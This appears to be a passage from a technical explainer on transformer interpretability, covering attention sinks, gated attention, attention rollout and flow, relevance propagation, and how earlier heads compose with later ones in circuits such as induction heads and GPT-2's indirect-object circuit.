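Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in models from the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. Each attention layer therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. This moves the token's vector towards a direction that makes an early MLP add very large numbers, known as massive activations, to a few entries of the residual stream. In each of the seven models they tested, more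 than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

The model rescales the first token's vector before the next attention step, which makes all but its largest entries tiny. The rescaled vector is almost the same whatever the first token was, so its key is nearly constant across texts. A head can therefore learn queries that match that key by default.

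But massive activations aren't essential to attention sinks. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and measured the sink ratio, the share of heads that give the first token a high average weight. An extra normalisation step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but lowered the sink ratio only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the sink in Qwen3 appeared at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts, before massive activations appeared at layer 6.

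### Competing explanations

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax, which forces a head to put its attention somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. Replacing softmax with sigmoid attention, which gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to 1, prevented sinks in models with up to a billion parameters. The paper describes a sink as a kind of bias that stores surplus attention without contributing to the values.

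Softmax may not be the only cause of such patterns. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, a model that carries a fixed-size state forward instead of using softmax attention. But Mamba has no attention weights in the usual sense, so the paper measures an analogue of them, and the cause may differ from the one in transformers.

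Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks limit how much a model mixes information between positions. Repeated averaging over many layers can make the vectors at different positions too similar, and a head that attends to the first token adds little to this mixing. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker.

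That result could also mean that a model always trained with a start marker malfunctions without one. In one of their small models, removing the marker raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Their other evidence is that larger models have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the start marker was 46.0 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73.5 percent in the 70-billion version and 78.3 percent in the 405-billion version.

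The two research groups disagree most clearly about context length. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with contexts of 128 tokens and many more with longer contexts. They infer that longer texts create more mixing for sinks to prevent. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, extending the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink ratio only from 42.1 to 46.0 percent. The ratio dropped to 13.0 percent when training ignored prediction errors at the first 1,024 positions, and to 1.2 percent when it ignored them at the first 2,048.

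If sinks mainly served to prevent excessive mixing in long texts, these models should have needed them at least as much as the others did. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help heads make local predictions by ignoring distant words. The explanations still overlap, since a head that is switched off also mixes less. The evidence that sinks switch heads off is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why models need this.

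### Gated attention

If sinks serve as an off switch, a head with a separate off switch should not need a sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's averaged values by a gate before the output matrix. The gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the residual stream at the attending position. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and from 83 to 4 percent in layer 21.

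They also tried weaker gates, which show what the switch has to do.

| Gate | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| **Separate number for each entry of each head** | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| **One number per head** | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| **Shared by all heads** | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| **Applied to values before averaging** | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| **Same for every input** | 36.4% | 5.917 |
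| **Limited to between 0.5 and 1** | 45.1% | 5.900 |

Attention to the first token nearly disappears only when the gate can close almost completely, acts on each head separately, and depends on the attending position. A gate on the values depends on the attended position instead, so it can't switch a head off for one query and on for another. The 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues showed the same pattern. Gates that depended on the current residual stream lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 percent to 4.5 percent when each entry had its own gate value, and to 6.4 percent when each head had one. A fixed gate for each entry lowered it only to 42.2 percent.

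*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* did not reproduce the effect, but its models had only about a million parameters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a smaller effect than Qiu and colleagues. Gating did not move the sink, but it reduced the attention the sink received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. In both gated and ungated models, putting an end-of-text marker in the middle of a text usually moved the strongest sink to that marker.

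Gating also helped with texts longer than those used in training. After Qiu and colleagues extended their models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a long-text benchmark, and the ungated one 31.7. Before the extension, the two models had almost equal scores at 32,000 tokens, so sinks seem to do little harm at lengths a model was trained on.

With gating, attention weights fall mostly on actual words, but the attention map no longer shows when a head is off. The average gate value in the best version was 0.116. At that value, a word with a weight of 0.9 enters the output at only about a tenth of full strength, while the map still shows 0.9.

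### Sinks in current models

Some developers instead build a sink into the softmax by adding a learned score with no value attached, as in DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gpt-oss-20b puts 34 to 48 percent of its attention on this sink, and the value at its first position is no longer unusually short. In the 124-million-parameter model, adding such a sink reduced attention to the first token from 6.0 to 0.5 percent and raised the length ratio of that token's value from 0.42 to 0.99.

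A built-in sink doesn't always replace the first token as the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the built-in sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design omits the built-in sink.

Ordinary sinks remain common in open models. Yang and Song counted a sink as present in a layer if at least half the heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. They found sinks in Gemma, Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GLM models. GPT-OSS also attends to the first token in its full-attention layers, but in the other layers the token soon falls outside the attention window. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports sink scores of about 60 to 85 for Qwen3-4B, compared with about 0.5 to 1 for a model with gated attention.

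Sinks are less consistent in Qwen3.6-27B, where only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. Yang and Song found a sink in at least one of these layers for 45 of 50 prompts that were 64 tokens long, but only 27 of 50 that were 256 tokens long. In the longer prompts, the sink usually disappeared by the next full-attention layer. Kimi K3 has gates in its 24 full-attention layers. Its developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of attention to the first token.

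## How layers mix information between positions

An attention map labels its columns with words, but only the heads in the first layer read vectors that stand for single words. From the second layer on, the residual stream at each position also contains whatever earlier heads copied there. In the capybara sentence, the invented head from the first section copies information from "capybara" to "sleeping". A later head that attends to "sleeping" may therefore read something about the capybara, although its map shows only attention to "sleeping".

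### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base in 2019 with a method they called hidden token attribution. They calculated how strongly the vector at one position in one layer responds to a small change in each input token's vector, then divided each response by their total to get each token's share.

On 408 examples averaging 58 tokens, a position's own token had a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the twelfth. It always had the largest share in the first three layers, but some other token had a larger share at 18 percent of positions by the sixth layer and at 30 percent in the last two. Near neighbours contributed the most in every layer, though the share from distant tokens grew in the later ones.

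A share of 10.7 percent is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. A learned linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the same text, also recovered 93 percent of the original tokens from the last layer. The column label is therefore still a reasonable way to identify the position, but it leaves out much of the information a head can read there.

### A three-token example

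Suppose a text has three tokens and a model has two layers with one head each. The table gives the attention weights that matter for the last token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1, from token 2** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| **Layer 1, from token 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Layer 2, from token 3** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If we ignore the residual connection for now, each layer replaces the vector at a position with a weighted average of the vectors that position attends to. After layer 1, the vector at position 2 is 80 percent token 1. In layer 2, position 3 takes 90 percent of its new vector from position 2, so 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of that vector comes from token 1, even though position 3 did not attend to token 1 in either layer.

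A real layer adds its output to the existing vector. If the old vector and the attention output each count for half, position 2 is 0.4 token 1 and 0.6 token 2 after layer 1. In layer 2, position 3 takes 0.45 of its vector from position 2 and keeps 0.55. Its final shares are 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 for token 1, 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for token 2 and 0.55 for token 3. Token 1's share is a quarter of what it was in the first calculation, even though the attention weights are the same.

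### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned the second calculation into a general method called attention rollout. Let W be a layer's attention map and I the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If one ignores what the values do to a vector, a layer with a residual connection multiplies the vectors by I + W. Each row of I + W sums to 2, so dividing by 2 gives proportions:

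A = ½ I + ½ W

Rollout multiplies these matrices together for all L layers:

R = A_L A_(L−1) ⋯ A_1

With two layers, the entry for attending position i and input token j is:

R_ij = Σ_k (A_2)_ik (A_1)_kj

Each term is one path, on which information moves from j to k in the first layer and from k to i in the second. A path's weight is the product of the weights along it. With more layers, rollout adds up the weights of all paths between two positions, one for each possible sequence of intermediate positions. For a 12-layer model, this takes only eleven matrix multiplications.

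Abnar and Zuidema average the attention maps of all the heads in a layer to get one matrix per layer. If one head out of 12 puts all its weight on token 1 and writes a long vector, while the other 11 attend elsewhere and write almost nothing, the average gives token 1 a weight of only one twelfth. Rollout also fixes the residual connection's share at one half, treats every value as an unchanged copy of the vector at its position, and leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation steps.

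Researchers still use the method in this form. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image classifier with the same half-and-half split and notes that the scores don't depend on which class the model predicts.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the entries of A as the capacities of pipes, so a single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For each input token, an algorithm finds the largest amount that could flow through the pipes between that token and the attending position.

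In the three-token example, the path to token 1 has capacities of 0.45 and 0.4, so its flow is 0.4, compared with 0.18 in rollout. The flows for tokens 2 and 3 are 0.45 and 0.55. The three flows add up to 1.4 because the algorithm treats each input token separately and can use the same capacity again. Each flow is therefore an upper limit on what could pass through the attention weights, not a share of a total. Flow is also slow to compute, since the computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

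To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with six layers of eight heads each to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the rank correlation between these effects and each kind of attention score, averaged over 2,000 examples.

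| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention weights** | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| **Rollout** | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| **Flow** | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods did much better than the ordinary attention weights. But the weights of the first layer, where each column is still a single word, did almost as well as six layers of rollout. In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the improvement nearly disappeared on film reviews. The correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects more generally that rollout shows how attention routes information inside the model but does not measure a token's influence on the prediction.

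### How much the residual stream keeps

The equal residual share is the easiest of these assumptions to check. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the vector lengths from the previous section to the whole attention step. For each position, it compared the length of the sum of the vectors from all other positions with the length of what came from the position itself. The table gives the average share from other positions in BERT-base.

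| What the measure includes | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| **Attention weights** | 97.1% |
| **Weighted and transformed vectors** | 85.2% |
| **Attention weights and an equal residual share** | 48.6% |
| **Weighted and transformed vectors and the actual residual stream** | 22.3% |
| **The same, with normalisation** | 18.8% |

Rollout's assumption therefore overstates the mixing in an average layer by a factor of about 2.6. The share was 37 percent in a tiny version of BERT and 15 percent in the large version, so deeper models mix less in each layer.

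This can be consistent with Brunner and colleagues' finding that a position's own token had less than a third of the total after a single layer, because their measure also covers the MLP and adds up contributions differently. Suppose a token contributes a vector of length 1 to its own position, and 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.04, all at right angles to one another. Adding the lengths gives the others 2.28, so the token's share is 30 percent. Adding the other tokens' vectors first gives a sum of length 0.30, so the token's share is 77 percent, which shows that a position can receive a little from many others and still hold mostly its original vector.

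Errors in the residual share compound with depth, particularly in models that generate text from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, and every later token passes some of its share to earlier tokens at each layer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that without residual connections, and with limits on the size of the weights, the cumulative attention of every position converges on the first token as layers are added.

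Suppose token 2 in a two-token text always divides its attention equally between the two tokens. After 12 layers, the share attributed to its own input is 0.02 percent without residual connections and 3 percent with rollout, which weights the residual stream and attention equally. If the residual stream counted for nine tenths of each layer, the share would be 54 percent.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the fixed half with a share measured in each layer:

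attention share = (‖new‖ + ‖attention output‖ − ‖old‖) / (2 ‖new‖)

The bars stand for length, and "old" and "new" are the residual stream before and after the attention step. If the old vector has length 10, and the attention output has length 2 and is at a right angle to it, attention's share is 0.11.

They compared the resulting profiles with each position's average influence on the predicted token, estimated from gradients. The comparison covered ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text. They measured error as how far the influence would have to move, as a fraction of the text's length, to turn one profile into the other. The average error was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with an equal share and 0.09 with the measured share. Only the profiles with the measured share showed that the first and last tokens have more influence than those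 in the middle.

As a further test, Herasimchyk and colleagues made the attention output in every layer 20 percent larger or smaller. Their rollout correctly predicted whether the influence of the earliest and latest tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons.

These results are strong evidence against the equal share, but they concern average positions, not particular words. For half the models, the calculation did not use the content of the text. The advantage also varied, and on texts of 2,048 tokens the equal share did nearly as well in the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, with an error of 0.15 compared with 0.14.

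A different problem arises when rollout's rows become too similar. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, used a classical result on products of such matrices to show that if every pair of rows differs only slightly, each row is close to the average row. Rollout then produces nearly the same scores whichever position one examines. In transformers trained to predict people's age from blood measurements, the rows grew more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads, and state that it is not a causal explanation.

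### Value composition and virtual heads

A better residual share doesn't tell an analyst what happens to the information on the way. In the three-token example, token 1 reaches position 3 through two heads. If OV₁ and OV₂ are their OV matrices, its exact contribution by that route is:

0.9 × 0.8 × OV₂ OV₁ x_1

In this example of value composition, the first head writes something at position 2, and the second head reads it as part of its value. If the second head reads none of the directions the first head writes to, the product OV₂ OV₁ is zero and nothing from token 1 arrives, though rollout would still give 0.18.

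Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like one head with its own attention map, W₂W₁, and its own OV matrix, OV₂ OV₁. Two previous-token heads in different layers make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often see heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already fill that role. A head that finds the subject of a sentence and one that finds the previous clause could also combine to find the subject of the previous clause.

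The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs in which the two heads are in different layers, and each pair is a possible virtual head. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, counted all the paths through a network of this kind. At each layer, a path either goes through one of H heads or skips the layer along the residual stream. The number of paths that go through a head in exactly *l* of the L layers is the number of ways to choose those layers times H^l, and the total number of paths is (H + 1)^L.

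With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are at most 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, such paths between one position's first vector and another's last. Each path sums over all the intermediate positions the information could have passed through, so counting those routes separately would give a far larger number. The count excludes the MLPs because they are nonlinear, which means their output can't be split exactly into a separate part for each path.

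About 38 percent of these paths go through a head in all 12 layers, while only 144 go through a single head. The few short paths may still contribute most to the model's predictions. Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer models on three tasks, then made predictions from random samples of paths of one length. Predictions from single-head paths were more than 80 percent accurate at recalling memorised labels and more than 60 percent accurate at sorting letters. Predictions from long paths were little better than guessing. However, long paths are so numerous that small samples may understate their combined contribution.

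Elhage and colleagues measured the effect of virtual heads, the paths that carry information through two attention heads in sequence, in a two-layer model without MLPs. They first recorded all the attention maps and kept them fixed. They then ran the model without adding any head's output to the residual stream, but saved what each head would have written. In the next run, they added those saved outputs in place of the new ones, so information could pass through one head but not two. The difference in prediction error between this run and the full model is the effect of the virtual heads, and it was small. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

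### Shortcuts that include the values

Since nobody can examine trillions of paths, practical methods compress each layer before combining it with the next. The simplest correction to rollout keeps the matrix multiplication but replaces the attention weights with scores based on the vectors that the heads write. These scores can be vector lengths, but length ignores direction. If two positions contribute 3 and −1 along the same direction, the total is 2, yet scoring by length would give the second position a quarter of the credit for an output that it reduced.

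ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead judges each contribution by its relation to the total. In the version that Herasimchyk and colleagues use for models with rotary encoding, a position's score is the amount by which the total would shrink without it, or 0 if the total would grow:

score(i, j) = max(0, ‖a_i‖ − ‖a_i − c_ij‖)

Here, c_ij is the vector that all the heads together write at position i from position j, and a_i is the sum of these vectors. Length means the sum of the entries' absolute values. In the example, removing the first contribution leaves −1, which has length 1, so its score is 2 − 1 = 1. Removing the second leaves 3, which is longer than 2, so its score is 0. Dividing each score by the total for its row gives proportions that one can multiply across layers, as in rollout.

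Because this method adds the heads' vectors before scoring them, it drops the assumption that all heads count equally. It still reduces each pair of positions in a layer to one number, so it can't detect when a later head is unaffected by the directions in which an earlier head wrote.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the model's output score as the total relevance and divides it among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this division backwards through the layers until it reaches the input tokens. Unlike rollout, LRP accounts for the value vectors and the MLPs, and it explains one particular prediction.

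Attention multiplies weights by values, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for a product between its factors. CP-LRP assigns all the relevance to the values and none to the attention weights. AttnLRP assigns half to each, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that equal division can give different answers for the same function. If a program computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the three numbers get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of them to zero would lower the result by 24 in either case.

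You and colleagues then compared the methods with leave-one-out scores in BERT-base. They computed these scores by masking one token at a time and measuring the change in the prediction, which requires a separate run of the model for every token. The table shows the average correlation on two collections of film reviews, SST (short reviews) and IMDB (long reviews).

| | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
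| **Attention rollout** | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **AttnLRP** | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| **CP-LRP** | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Rollout did worst of the three, and much worse than it did on the verb task. This may be partly because a word can count for or against a prediction, while rollout scores are never negative. CP-LRP's advantage on SST came mostly from skipping the softmax step in the middle and later layers.

Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. If a long review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", masking either word may barely change the prediction because the other remains. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two orders' effects on the prediction. On IMDB, the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP, 6.36 for AttnLRP, 3.14 for leave-one-out and 1.47 for rollout. A low correlation with leave-one-out on long texts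 is therefore weak evidence against a method, although rollout did poorly on both tests.

CP-LRP traces information through the values while holding every attention weight fixed, so it would assign no relevance to a word whose only effect was to change where a later head attended.

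## How earlier heads set what later heads attend to

Each head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, so an earlier head that writes there can change where a later head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this query composition if the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, and key composition if it enters the key. In both cases, a large attention weight between two positions can result from information that a head in an earlier layer copied from a third position. Value composition changes what the later head copies, not where it attends.

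### Four terms in one score

Suppose a model has two layers and no MLPs. After the first layer, the residual stream at position i is x_i + h_i, where x_i is the token's original vector and h_i is the sum of what the first-layer heads wrote there. A head in the second layer compares this with x_j + h_j. If QK is that head's QK matrix, and we leave out the division by √d_head, the score is:

(x_i + h_i)ᵀ QK (x_j + h_j) = x_iᵀ QK x_j + h_iᵀ QK x_j + x_iᵀ QK h_j + h_iᵀ QK h_j

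| Term | Type | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| **x_iᵀ QK x_j** | Direct | The token at i with the token at j |
| **h_iᵀ QK x_j** | Query composition | What earlier heads wrote at i with the token at j |
| **x_iᵀ QK h_j** | Key composition | The token at i with what earlier heads wrote at j |
| **h_iᵀ QK h_j** | Both | What earlier heads wrote at i with what they wrote at j |

The vectors h_i and h_j also contain information from other positions. If the first layer has a single head with attention weights w and OV matrix OV₁, the third term is:

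x_iᵀ QK h_j = Σ_m w_jm x_iᵀ QK OV₁ x_m

The position m is any position that j attended to in the first layer. The score between i and j can therefore depend on a word at m, even though the second-layer attention map shows only a line from i to j. The fourth term can involve four different positions.

Attention scores in deeper models have many more terms. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads the sum of the original vector and the outputs of 132 heads and 11 MLPs, so each side of the dot product has 144 parts and each score is the sum of more than 20,000 terms.

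The weights show which terms could be large. Elhage and colleagues multiply a later head's QK matrix by an earlier head's OV matrix and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. A relatively small product means the later head hardly reads what the earlier one writes. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the clearest composition was between a previous-token head in the first layer and several second-layer heads, which read its output in their keys. After fixing a bug in this measurement, the researchers found that two of those second-layer heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

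### The induction circuit

The second-layer heads in that model are induction heads. If the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the model's predicted probability that the same token comes next. In the text "Aunt Sally smiled. Aunt", it attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally".

The original vector for "Sally" contains no information about the preceding word, so an earlier layer has to add it. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from "Sally" to "Aunt" and adds the information that "Sally" follows "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally". It adds information about the preceding word at every other position too. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches the information added at "Sally", and the head's OV matrix copies "Sally" to the output.

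The table shows this with invented numbers, treating the text as four tokens. A match adds 4 to the score, and nothing else affects it.

| | Aunt | Sally | smiled | Aunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mark from the first layer** | None | Follows "Aunt" | Follows "Sally" | Follows "smiled" |
| **Score from the second "Aunt"** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weight from the second "Aunt"** | 0.017 | 0.948 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

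The score of 4 comes entirely from key composition. If the text began with "Uncle" instead, the mark at "Sally" would no longer match, all four scores would be 0, and the weight on "Sally" would drop to 0.25. The induction head's map correctly shows where the model gets the word "Sally", but the head attends there because of the first "Aunt", which receives a weight of only 0.017.

The previous-token head's attention map is also easy to misread. It looks like a simple positional pattern, and someone who didn't know about key composition would miss the head's role in the prediction. Elhage and colleagues add that gradient-based measures of importance could have the same problem. When an induction head already puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change to the key there barely changes the weight, so the token before that position appears unimportant.

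The induction heads also followed this rule when the model was given a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so their attention doesn't depend on which words usually occur together. When the current token has no earlier copy, the heads attend to the first token, which serves as a sink.

Query composition can produce the same map in another way. In a model like GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream, an earlier head can attend from the second "Aunt" to the first and copy its position. The later head's query can then match the next position, where "Sally" is. Elhage and colleagues mention this as a second possible algorithm. We can't tell from the later head's map alone which of the two produced it.

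Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how much induction heads matter in 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, it rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, as induction heads formed. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

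Olsson and colleagues tested key composition more directly by changing the architecture. They replaced each head's key at a position with a learned mixture of that key and the one before it. This gives the keys information about the preceding token, which normally requires an earlier head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

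In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, so it doesn't establish that induction heads account for most of their in-context learning.

### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues looked for this circuit in a much larger model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally".

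Both steps appeared, but with more general features than in the four-token example. In the first step, the heads that match first names with titles attend from "Sally" to "Aunt". They turn "Aunt" features at the first position into features at "Sally" that mean the previous token was "Aunt". In the second step, a small set of heads attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". QK attribution showed two reasons for this that were also found in the "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt: a general preference for names and a match between features for the name of an aunt or uncle.

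To test the second step, the researchers chose the heads that contributed most to carrying "Sally" forward, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. In those heads, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys only. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally".

This result is strong evidence of key composition because the intervention didn't change the values, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The experiment doesn't test the first step. The evidence for that step comes from the attributions. The researchers also had to change many heads, probably because other heads compensate. When they held the attention weights of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many changes were enough.

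Luger and colleagues found a similar progression across the layers of the same model. Induction heads in early layers often match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. Some match words with their translations or antonyms, others match the first item of one list with the first item of another, and one matches "aunt" with "uncle". They applied the same analysis to the rhyme-matching head described earlier and found that only its matching is loose. Once it has attended to a line break, it copies the line break as literally as any other induction head.

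### A Zambia feature on the word "a"

An earlier head can also write information unrelated to the word at that position. Luger and colleagues found such a case while checking the head for same-set suppression, in which a country attends more to foreign cities than to its own. In one text, the head's attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" was 0.87, although "a" was part of an unrelated phrase about having had a real laugh.

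In the QK attribution, the pairing of an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambia feature on the key side contributed most. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. This fits the head's usual pattern of linking a place that belongs in the text to one that doesn't.

The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the attention to "a".

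| Place | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| **Ivory Coast** | 0.87 |
| **Zambia** | 0.08 |
| **Lusaka, the capital of Zambia** | 0.10 |
| **51 other African countries (median)** | 0.27 |

The low values for Zambia and its capital support the explanation. But the typical foreign country also received much less attention than Ivory Coast did, so being foreign doesn't fully explain the 0.87.

Luger and colleagues also looked for the source of the Zambia feature at "a". The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation, so they searched for a head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the later head reads in its keys. This part of the explanation is based on the earlier head's attention and weights, whereas the replacements tested only the query side.

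The complete route therefore runs from "chikumbuso" to "a" in one layer and from "a" to "Ivory" in another. The second map shows only the link between "Ivory" and "a".

### Heads that change other heads' queries

The best-known example of query composition comes from GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples.

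The last step is easy to see on an attention map. A few heads in the late layers, called name movers, attend from the final "to" to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output. The map doesn't show why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

Wang and colleagues traced the preference backwards with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They made the replacement only on the path from that head to the name movers' queries, so the head's other effects stayed the same.

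Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through this route. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four S-inhibition heads because they reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", where they collect information about the repeated name.

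The full circuit uses all three types of composition:

| Type | Earlier heads | Later heads | What the earlier heads provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key** | Previous-token heads, at "went" | Induction heads, at the second "John" | A mark that "went" follows "John" |
| **Value** | Induction and duplicate-token heads, at the second "John" | S-inhibition heads, at the final "to" | The fact that "John" is repeated, and where it first appeared |
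| **Query** | S-inhibition heads, at the final "to" | Name movers, at the final "to" | A signal to avoid the first "John" |

The duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. According to Cao and colleagues, one of the previous-token heads is head 11 in layer 4, which looked like an adjective finder on the capybara sentence. They also examined an induction head in layer 5 that attends from the second "John" to "went". Its query and key matched mainly through a "names" part of the query and a "token followed a name" part of the key. Editing both parts removed the induction pattern.

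The signal to the name movers includes both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position matters more. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell. Altering the position information from the induction and duplicate-token heads caused at least 88 percent of that drop, while changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8 percent.

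If the model uses this mechanism, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model rate "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for the ordinary sentences. Adding a third mention of "John" instead had no such effect. The researchers point out that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

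The circuit contains 26 heads. When everything outside the circuit was replaced by average outputs, the model kept 87 percent of its preference for the correct name. But the explanation is incomplete. Removing some sets of heads made the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 87 percent of the original preference, and other heads take over when the name movers stop working.

Later methods can recover the links with less work. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) split each score into contributions from earlier components. They measured how much each contribution varied across the row, because softmax cancels any part that is the same at every position. Running the model once per sentence, they recovered all three composition links in this circuit and labelled each as query, key or value composition.

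### Tracing the signals automatically

A list of connected heads doesn't show which part of an earlier head's output affects a later head's attention. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a method to find that part. When a head attends from one position to another, the method searches for the fewest earlier components, and the smallest subspace they write to, such that removing their contributions in that subspace would stop the head from attending there.

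The candidate directions are the paired singular vectors of the QK matrix. Franco (2024) had already found in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that a few of these directions are often enough to represent the signals between heads in GPT-2 small.

The method in Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* handles softmax by replacing the attention weight with relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average of the other scores in the row. For scores of 0, 4, 0 and 0, the relative attention to the second position is 4. This quantity is linear in the scores, so the method can divide it exactly among directions and then among earlier components. It keeps the fewest pieces that add up to the total. Some of the signals it found control attention sinks, so earlier components help determine when a later head attends to a sink.

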